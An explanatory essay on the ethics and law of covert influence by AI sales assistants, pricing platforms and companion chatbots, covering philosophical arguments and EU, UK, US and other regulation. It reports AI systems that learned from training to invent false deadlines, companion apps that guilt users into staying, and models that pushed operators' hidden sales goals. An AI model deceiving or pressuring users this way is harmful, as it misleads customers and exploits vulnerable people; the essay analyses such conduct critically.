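Many critics think covert influence is wrong because it undermines autonomy. They argue that a choice belongs to a person only if it comes from their own reasoning about their real situation, that hidden influence interferes with this reasoning, and that nobody may interfere with another person's reasoning without permission.

The philosopher Sarah Buss disputes this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, Buss argues that manipulators don't take choice away, because they usually depend on their victims to make a choice. She also denies that an autonomous person would want to be free of all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it and few people would prefer to do without.

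Defenders of the autonomy argument can reply that false beliefs make people less able to get what they want. A customer who wants the cheapest cover and hurries because of an invented deadline is still acting on their own values, but is less likely to find it. This reply works well for falsehoods but barely applies to the tailored discount, which helps the customer pay less.

Massimo Renzo instead argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses someone's ability to reason as a tool for the manipulator's own ends. This fits an assistant tuned only to win acceptances. But if a broker happens to give a customer a good reason to accept, the customer really does have that reason, so it's unclear that the broker has used the customer merely as a tool.

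Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The invented deadline is a lie and the hidden £30 breaks a duty of honest advice, so these familiar wrongs may fully explain what is wrong in both cases. The encyclopedia entry replies that Gibert has to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation. If the broker deliberately holds back a reminder until late on 30 June, the reminder contains no lie, so Gibert would need something like a right to timely advice to explain why the delay is wrong.

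### Consent

Consent normally makes a sale permissible. Critics argue that it doesn't if the person lacked important information or was under someone else's control, and that covert influence often involves at least one of these conditions.

Nobody knows everything about what they buy, so if every gap in knowledge invalidated consent, hardly any sale would be valid. Critics therefore need to say which gaps matter. They could use the test for covert omissions, under which a gap matters if the missing fact is a good reason to choose differently. By that test, the insurer's reason for offering £40 off may not matter if the customer would have taken the discount even if they had known it.

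Control can be a problem even if the person knows all the facts. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) discusses payments to people who join medical trials. It gives the hypothetical example of someone who distrusts the researchers and strongly prefers not to take part, but can't resist the money. Their participation is involuntary even if they understand the risks perfectly and face no unusual danger. Al and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary reluctance by asking whether the person, looking back on how they decided, would feel that the decision wasn't really theirs. Al and colleagues also suggest a provisional limit of €100 on incentives, not counting expenses and payment for time.

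Their opponents answer that ethics committees already reject trials with unreasonable risks, that low payments may exploit participants, and that people take jobs for money. Al and colleagues reply that a trial intervenes in someone's body or life, so consent to it must meet a higher standard than consent to a job. By that reasoning, the standard for buying insurance is also lower, and £40 is unlikely to breach it.

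Their proposal to measure the problem by tracking regret and how many people drop out would still be useful. A broker could show a countdown to a random half of its customers and compare how many in each half cancelled in the following weeks. If more of the hurried customers cancelled, some of them had probably agreed to something they didn't want.

### Exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that this can happen even in a deal that benefits both sides. It cites the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who objected to setting a price by one buyer's desperation. In his view, a merchant may charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with plenty, provided the buyers can afford it, because that is the market price there. But if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust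 to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000.

The same objection applies to pay. In the earlier calculation, a platform's best offer for a trip was £12 to one driver and £10 to another who needed money that night. If £12 is the usual rate, the £10 offer is wrong under Locke's principle. The principle doesn't rule out the £40 discount, because the customer pays less than the usual price. It becomes hard to apply once a company sets every price individually, because there is no usual price to compare with.

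Defenders of the platform can reply with some force that it could have sent the trip to another driver without wronging this one, who would rather have £10 than nothing. It seems odd that an offer both sides prefer could be worse than no offer. Faraci (2019) argues in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* that employment can be wrongfully exploitative even when both sides consent and benefit, though outsiders may still have reason not to prevent it.

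Calling the £10 offer exploitative doesn't by itself show that banning individual pay would make drivers better off. Suppose a rule forced the platform to offer both drivers the same amount, and the platform thought each was equally likely to get the trip. Its most profitable single offer would then be £10. The driver who needs money would gain nothing from the rule and the other would lose £2, though with different numbers the rule could help.

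### Sunstein's right against manipulation

*The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, and that some manipulators are thieves, such as those who hide terms or automatically enrol people in programmes that take their money and time. *Preventing Theft* (Sunstein, 2025) adds the example of "sludge", meaning obstacles that make it harder to do something, such as cancel a subscription.

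Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, gives two grounds for a right not to be manipulated. The first, from Kant, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The second is that a manipulator who replaces people's choices is likely to make them worse off, because people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do.

The comparison with theft fits the renewal's invented deadline better than its £40 discount. A customer who misses a £430 policy because of the deadline pays £50 more than necessary, while the discount takes away nothing the customer already had.

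Sunstein raises the main objection to turning the moral right not to be manipulated into a legal one. People disagree about what manipulation is, so a law against it could be too vague to follow or could forbid harmless influence. He therefore proposes that the law start with the worst practices, including some that may not count as fraud or deception.

The welfare argument has its own weakness when the manipulator is an AI system. A system with years of purchase records may have more accurate information about some things than the customer does, such as how much they spend on cancelled trips. But if a seller tunes the system on which offers customers accept, the system uses this information to predict what the customer will agree to, which may not be what is good for them. The argument therefore still holds for sellers' systems, but it is less secure for a system that really works for the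 user.

Claims of manipulation also risk being condescending. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation notes that people can use such claims to dismiss the choices of others, especially those outside the elite. An expert who thinks nobody sensible would buy a product may conclude that its buyers were manipulated. Starting the analysis with hidden terms reduces this risk, because buyers can usually agree that they didn't want those terms.

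### Power that people can't check

All of these arguments concern what might be wrong with a particular offer. Republican political philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, worry about the power of whoever makes the offer. They use "domination" to mean being subject to power that one can't check, even if its holder uses it kindly. For example, a slave is dominated even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, because the master still could.

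A platform that can lower one driver's pay, shorten the time to respond to an offer or send fewer trips, without explanation or appeal, has this kind of power even when it doesn't use it. This helps explain why the driver who had refused two jobs then accepted unsuitable ones. Uber may never have penalised a refusal, but the driver couldn't find out and so acted as if it had.

Whether this influence amounts to domination depends on people's alternatives as much as on the AI system. The usual objection to the charge is that every shop can change its prices, yet nobody thinks the corner shop dominates its customers, because they can go elsewhere. A home insurance customer with ten days left can also go elsewhere. American drivers and passengers are less able to, since they have little choice beyond Uber and Lyft. The AI system makes it easier to use this power on one person at a time.

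Unequal knowledge adds to this power, because a company can compare thousands of conversations while each customer sees only one. Knowing more isn't wrong in itself, since patients want doctors who know more than they do. But a patient can ask a doctor to explain the advice and complain about it.

It may be much less clear who is responsible when an AI system has learned to pressure customers with deadlines, because nobody decided to hurry them. One answer is to hold the broker responsible anyway, because it chose what to reward and could have read the conversations. That seems fair as long as the broker had some way to check for this pressure.

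Incentives may also harm democratic decisions. According to Garvey, Grant fears that people who live among incentives become "passive, self-interested, predictable and manipulable", and so worse citizens. Grant's evidence about blood donors and schoolchildren falls well short of showing this. The flat owners are a clearer warning, because each gained by selling a vote but they lost as a group. The defence from voluntariness doesn't address this harm, because it applies to one person's bargain at a time and the harm arises only when the votes are added together.

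The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that people in a democracy shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. An AI system that argues for a policy on an operator's instructions, while hiding that it has instructions, clearly falls short of this ideal, as do many human politicians.

### The comparison with human sellers

Human sellers invent deadlines, remember who is short of money and earn commission. An invented deadline is a lie whether a person or an AI system tells it. A defender of AI sellers can reasonably argue that practices people tolerate in human sellers are also acceptable from a machine. Whether that argument holds depends largely on whether an AI system's scale, memory and tailoring make a moral difference.

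Using a tactic on more customers increases the total harm without making any one customer's loss worse. If a tactic costs each of a million customers £3, they lose £3 million in total, but none of them loses enough to bother complaining. A market trader who plays the same trick on 50 people takes only £150.

An AI system's memory matters when it carries information from one setting to another. A customer may mention money worries to explain a late payment, and months later the system can use the remark to set a discount. A human seller might do the same, though they would have to remember the remark and connect it with the sale. But most customers will be grateful if the system uses its memory to avoid asking the same question twice.

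Tailoring can direct pressure at the people least able to resist it, such as customers who mention being short of money, so an ordinary customer who tests the assistant may see nothing wrong. But tailoring can also match people with suitable policies, and it doesn't make a fair discount unfair.

AI sellers are in some ways easier to correct than human ones. A firm with a thousand salespeople has to train and supervise all of them, while a broker using an AI assistant can change one instruction, block every unsupported deadline and keep the conversations for inspection. So a company that knows its assistant invents deadlines has less excuse for letting it continue than a manager with one dishonest salesperson.

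Comparisons with human manipulators can also mislead because people often manipulate from a position of weakness. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to women who could not pursue their ends openly. A worker may have no better way to get a day off than to flatter a domineering boss, whereas an insurer can simply offer a lower price.

### Steering people towards good outcomes

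Some covert influence is meant to help. The trust-game system that steered investors towards equal payouts is one example, and a health app that makes exercise seem more urgent than it is would be another. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms people, such influence would not be wrong when it helps.

Most people don't accept that manipulation is always wrong. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend seems justified, though helping her openly would have been better. Philosophers call an act like this wrong "pro tanto", meaning that something counts against it even if other reasons outweigh it. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people constantly use small amounts of it to put each other at ease.

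Health incentives are easier to defend when they support a decision the person has already made. *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion* argues that incentives sometimes promote autonomy. The concern that incentives distort decisions is greatest when the person hasn't yet considered the options and the action is risky or unpleasant to them. Someone who has resolved to stop smoking and signs up for weekly rewards is using the incentive on themselves. An app that secretly times rewards to make its users smoke less may produce the same result, but the users never chose the goal and can't decide to drop it.

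Renzo would object to the app even if its users did want to stop, because it decides for them how to pursue their own goal. This objection seems too strict for small things, such as a well-timed reminder. It is more convincing when the method includes a lie, such as a false warning that a place on a course is about to be taken.

The friend of the abused woman may have run out of honest arguments. An AI system is rarely in that position, because it can tell the user what it is trying to do in one sentence. A developer might object that disclosure would weaken the influence. Disclosure did remove most of a chatbot's influence in the experiment that exposed its tactics, but that chatbot was promoting harmful beliefs. If people would resist a helpful system just as strongly once they understood it, the developer should find out why before deciding that they are better off not knowing.

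## What laws and company rules forbid

Most laws on misleading or pressuring people don't mention AI and apply equally whether the customer is dealing with a salesperson, a web page or a language model. They differ mainly in what a regulator has to prove, which may be a false statement, a distorted choice, serious harm or a failure to disclose something.

Three versions of the renewal produce different results under these laws: the invented deadline, the tailored £40 discount, and a real 20-minute deadline that the assistant sets only for customers it expects to compare policies. The broker in the example is British, so we assume it also sells to customers in the EU.

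### False deadlines

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unlawful. One is falsely claiming that a product, or the terms on offer, will be available only for a very limited time, to make consumers decide at once without enough time for an informed choice. A regulator has to prove that the claim was false and was meant to rush consumers, but doesn't have to prove that anyone hurried. The invented deadline breaks this rule, but the real deadline and the discount don't, because neither involves a false statement.

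Purpose is hard to prove if an assistant learned to give the false deadline by training on acceptances and nobody at the broker knew. A regulator can then use the directive's general ban on misleading statements, which doesn't require intent to mislead but does require that the statement be likely to change an average consumer's decision.

Britain kept the ban on false time limits after leaving the EU. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide such cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Before that, it had to go to court or obtain promises from companies. In 2024 the voucher site Wowcher promised to change its countdown timers. It also promised more than £4 million in credit to customers who had joined a membership scheme without realising. The same year, the regulator took the mattress seller Emma Sleep to court. In November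 2025 it opened its first cases under the new powers, including one on whether the furniture seller Wayfair ended its time-limited sales when it said it would.

India's consumer authority issued guidelines in 2023 that list 13 dark patterns, starting with "false urgency", and cover implied claims as well as explicit ones. In November 2025 the government announced that 26 large online platforms had declared themselves free of dark patterns. Such self-declarations are weak evidence of compliance.

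The United States has no federal law specifically about countdowns. The FTC relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and its staff included fake timers in a 2022 report on dark patterns. In the agency's biggest settlement in this area, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without clear consent and made cancelling difficult. States can bring similar cases. In 2022 New York's attorney general obtained $2.6 million from Fareportal, a travel agency that had shown customers made-up numbers for how many tickets were left and how many people were looking at the same flight.

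### Distorted choices

Regulators can also act against some pressure that involves no lie. The EU directive forbids aggressive practices, which include using a position of power to pressure a consumer. It also bans any practice that falls short of professional standards and is likely to distort an average consumer's behavior. If a practice targets a particular group, or mainly affects people whose vulnerability the trader could have foreseen, the regulator judges it by its likely effect on an average member of that group.

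In 2024 the Dutch consumer regulator ACM fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over the shop in its game Fortnite, which many children play. Some of the shop's timers were misleading because the items stayed on sale after the timers ran out. ACM also objected to the pressure that short offers put on children. It required Epic to stop showing Dutch players under 18 any item available for less than 48 hours, even if the item really would disappear.

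The real deadline tailored to the customer is harder to challenge. The broker has little power over an adult with ten days of cover left, who can buy from another insurer. A regulator could argue that giving a deadline only to people who would otherwise compare policies falls short of professional standards, and the broker's records might show that this happened. The broker would reply that it may withdraw its price whenever it likes. The £40 discount is even harder to challenge because it lowers the price without making the customer's choice less informed.

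The Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, to build interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely. The rule doesn't cover a broker selling on its own website, or practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, so it adds little to the existing rules on countdowns. It matters more for designs that keep people online. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reached a preliminary view that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

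### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. As of early December, the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the proposal. The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that the Act would apply directly in every member state, whereas the directive works through 27 sets of national law.

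The EU's draft Digital Fairness Act would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise seriously distort their behaviour, and it lists dark patterns that would always be unfair. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban covers spoken as well as visual interfaces, and the list includes false or ambiguous claims about a product's availability or popularity. The Commission could add to the list. An earlier draft also listed repeated low-stock warnings during checkout, apparently even true ones, according to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*.

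A deadline that is real but tailored isn't obviously on the list, so a regulator would have to rely on the general ban and show that the deadline was likely to distort behaviour. The proposal would make that easier to prove by letting a court or regulator order a company to hand over evidence of how a practice works and affects consumers, and hold a refusal against the company. If the broker had tested the deadline on half its customers, the results could become evidence against it.

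Personalised prices would generally remain legal. The proposal bans them only if they rely on profiling and are reasonably likely to cause harm, and the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or is vulnerable because of age, credulity, disability or personal circumstances. A customer who tells the assistant about money trouble gives the broker some evidence that they are vulnerable. But a £40 discount does them no obvious harm unless the broker offers everyone else £60.

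The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. However, it could investigate only large companies whose practices affect consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, which together contain at least two-thirds of the EU's population, according to The National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*. A broker that sells in three countries would still deal with national authorities.

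### The AI Act's test of serious harm

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are all met.

The first condition is that someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the company that supplies the assistant and the broker that runs it. Research before a product's release is exempt unless it involves testing on real customers.

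The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The invented deadline is deceptive, even if nobody intended the assistant to learn it. On this point the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' work on how systems pick up manipulation from training. It makes an exception for incidental behaviour if the supplier has taken suitable precautions. A remark that training reinforced because it got people to accept doesn't look incidental.

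A real deadline tailored to the person isn't deceptive, but it could be "purposefully manipulative". The Commission uses that term for techniques that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. It adds that people can notice a technique and still be unable to resist it. So the broker couldn't avoid the ban just by telling the truth or showing the countdown openly.

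The third condition is that the technique has the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission counts knowledge of the available options as part of an informed decision. The technique therefore probably meets this condition if a customer renews for £480 because the invented deadline left no time to find the £430 policy. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react, but they can look at one person's case if the manipulation was highly personalised.

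The last condition is that the resulting behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Regulators consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the Commission also says the effect on each individual must be significant. A £50 loss almost certainly isn't significant, even if a million customers suffer it. So both the invented and the real deadline probably fall outside the AI Act's ban. The ban could apply if either deadline led someone to buy a policy whose hidden exclusion left them without money to repair a flooded house.

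US law treats small losses differently. The FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Since 1980 the agency has held that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. A million losses of £50 could therefore count as substantial, although customers who could easily have checked the deadline might be considered able to avoid the loss.

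Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Its conditions are similar to those of Article 5(1)(a), including significant harm, but it doesn't require the system to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says that temporary difficulties such as unemployment or over-indebtedness may count, though two missed payments might not be enough to show over-indebtedness. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it, but a company that exploits it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

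The tailored discount probably isn't covered by this ban either. The Commission describes exploitation as using a vulnerability in a way that harms the person or others, and a lower price normally helps the customer. The Commission would worry more if vulnerable customers paid more than others. One of its examples is an insurer that uses AI to charge people on lower incomes more for the same cover, which can become a significant burden. If the broker gave this customer £40 off and everyone else £60, the case would be similar in principle, but a £20 difference is very small.

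| Law | Invented deadline | Real tailored deadline | £40 tailored discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on false time limits | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU general rules on unfair practices | Forbidden if likely to change decisions | Open to challenge | Probably allowed |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Forbidden | Open to challenge | Allowed unless likely to harm someone the trader knows is vulnerable |
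| AI Act, manipulation | Allowed unless serious harm is likely | Allowed unless serious harm is likely | Probably allowed |
| AI Act, exploiting vulnerability | Allowed unless it exploits a protected vulnerability and serious harm is likely | Same as for the invented deadline | Probably allowed |

The AI Act adds little protection against everyday sales pressure. The European Commission wants regulators to interpret the Act's bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines, and leaves smaller harms to consumer law.

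### Hidden facts

Other rules require companies to disclose facts that customers would want to know. Under the 2005 directive, a trader may not hide its commercial intent or leave out information that an average consumer needs, if doing so is likely to change the consumer's decision. EU insurance rules require brokers to act in their customers' best interests and to say whether an insurer pays them commission. The broker must therefore reveal that it earns commission on the renewal, but the rules don't generally require it to tell a private customer that the amount is £30.

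The Digital Fairness Act would let consumers set the main limits on what an AI agent buys for them and decide which purchases it must check with them first. The agent's provider would have to disclose any payments it receives from sellers. Disclosure would address the conflict of interest behind the £30, though the assistant in the renewal example works for the broker rather than the consumer.

Since November 2025, New York has required shops that set a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display the label "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The penalty is up to $1,000 for each violation. The law exempts insurers, so the label wouldn't appear on a home insurance renewal. Ride-hailing companies also don't have to show it when they use a passenger's location to calculate a fare from distance and time. The label gives customers a reason to check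 elsewhere, but little help in judging the offer, because it doesn't show which data the seller used or whether the price is higher or lower than usual.

### Companion chatbots

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots, and some of the rules directly address emotional pressure. Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies to tell users at the start that the chatbot isn't human, and to repeat this every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

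The rules on pressure protect only minors. If a company knows that a user is under 18, or aims the chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the law's examples include imitating a romantic partner and asking for purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to keep the relationship going. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists simulated distress as another example and adds that violations count as unfair or deceptive practices under the state's consumer protection law.

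These examples fit several of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps, such as a plea that the chatbot needs the user. They fit less well with the tactic that kept people longest, a hint that there is one more thing to say. That tactic works through curiosity, so a company could argue that it doesn't prolong an emotional relationship.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Companies must tell users they are talking to a chatbot if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Unlike the laws in Washington and Oregon, it doesn't ban manipulative engagement, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). An early version would have required companies to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, but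 legislators removed that requirement.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission distinguishes an AI companion that is merely engaging from one that makes people so dependent that serious psychological harm is likely. The Digital Fairness Act wouldn't require proof of such harm. It would let adults switch off features that simulate a relationship to keep them using a product, or that reward them for returning at set times. People who never find the switch wouldn't benefit, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how clearly companies present it.

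In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personality. The draft required companion apps to offer an easy way to exit and to stop when a user asks to leave. Such a rule would be easier to check than a ban on manipulation, because an inspector could say goodbye and see whether the app stops. It would also cover apps that try to keep a departing user by hinting at something not yet revealed.

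### Deadlines and pay at work

Consumer law generally doesn't protect drivers or delivery riders from the platform that pays them. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, fills part of this gap. It forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. A platform can break this rule without lying to workers. For example, a delivery deadline that a rider can meet only by running red lights could break it even if the deadline is real and the rider knows how the platform calculates it.

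The directive also forbids platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state. It requires them to explain the main factors behind automated decisions, including decisions on pay, so drivers could learn whether refusing trips affects later offers. Uber drivers in Britain couldn't tell this from the app. But the directive doesn't ban individual pay offers, and its effect will depend on how much detail national regulators demand.

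China addressed algorithmic deadlines earlier, in July 2021, when its market regulator and other agencies told food delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" when assessing riders, and to relax delivery times where appropriate. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 also require companies to protect workers' rights when software assigns orders and sets pay, hours and penalties. The same rules forbid unreasonable differences in price based on a consumer's habits or preferences. Meituan didn't promise to replace its late fines until December 2024, more than three years after the first instructions.

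### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies also publish rules for their own models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets operators restrict or adjust what Claude does but not turn it against users. Operators can't order Claude to manipulate users, for example through false urgency, threats or exploiting their emotions. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when this is "accurate and relevant". The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

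Under these rules, Claude would have to refuse to announce the invented deadline. It could mention the £40 discount, since saving money is a relevant appeal to self-interest, but it might not be comfortable disclosing that the customer's missed payments prompted the offer. The real deadline tailored to the customer falls between these two cases, because Claude would be giving true and useful information about a limit that exists only to stop the customer comparing policies.

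OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue its own agenda by steering users, including through psychological manipulation or hiding relevant facts. The rule applies less clearly when the agenda is the operator's, such as a broker's wish for more renewals. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but that policy concerns models powerful enough to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. An ordinary countdown falls far below that level, and also below the AI Act's threshold of harm.

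A model's behavior may not match such rules. In Jiang and colleagues' test of hidden sales goals, OpenAI's model hardly ever pushed the operator's option, while three Gemini models usually did. OpenAI's model resisted operators' goals more than the rule about the assistant's own agenda would require. The test can't show whether the published document or some other part of the training caused this.

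Customers usually can't enforce a company's published rules, and the company can rewrite them at any time. But a company that publicly promises one thing and does another may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC or a state attorney general might have a case against it.

### The risk of banning ordinary selling

Businesses object that broader rules are unnecessary. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that existing EU law already covers false urgency and manipulative design, and that a Digital Fairness Act would only duplicate it. In the opinion piece *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Goutbeek (2025) reports similar arguments from Apple, Google and TikTok and disagrees with them.

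Invented deadlines have been illegal in the EU for two decades, but existing law gives no clear answer on real deadlines tailored to the person. The ban hasn't stopped the practice. In the European Commission's Black Friday check, more than half of the traders that used timers or similar pressure did so misleadingly. The Commission also says that over 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative tactics, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, but that figure covers many practices besides urgency. Both figures support stronger enforcement more than new definitions.

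A more serious objection is that a broad ban would be hard to follow. In *The Digital Fairness Act*, the British trade body techUK calls the proposal's general definition of dark patterns somewhat vague and complains that the Commission hasn't clarified which personal misfortunes would make a tailored price illegal. A seller can check its stock records to confirm that three seats are left, but would find it much harder to predict whether a court will decide that an honest countdown distorted people's choices.

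According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, the Commission's consultation even covered urgency claims where the offer or stock really is limited. Banning all such claims would go too far. A bakery that halves its prices for the last hour is telling customers something useful, and a theatre has to stop selling tickets when the play begins. The AI Act avoids this problem with its high threshold of harm, and its preamble says that ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself. But this caution means the Act misses most of the pressure customers face.

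A law can also protect customers by giving them more time, without anyone having to decide whether a deadline is manipulative. British customers usually have 14 days to cancel a new home insurance policy. Someone who bought under a real 20-minute deadline can keep comparing and switch if they find the same cover for £430, though they may have to pay for the days they were covered. The right to cancel helps only people who keep looking after they buy.

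EU mortgage law gives borrowers at least seven days to compare offers and think, either before signing or as a right to withdraw afterwards. If a country chooses the period before signing, the lender has to keep its offer open for the whole period, so it can't pressure the borrower with an offer that expires sooner. Seven days would be too long for a bus ticket, but a one-day minimum for insurance renewals would barely affect honest sellers and would make a 20-minute deadline useless. The Indian Express' *Companies risk fines of 6% global turnover for unfair digital trade practices* quotes the campaign group Finance Watch as complaining that the Digital Fairness Act's dark-pattern rules do too little for customers of financial services. A minimum time to decide would be one way to strengthen those rules.
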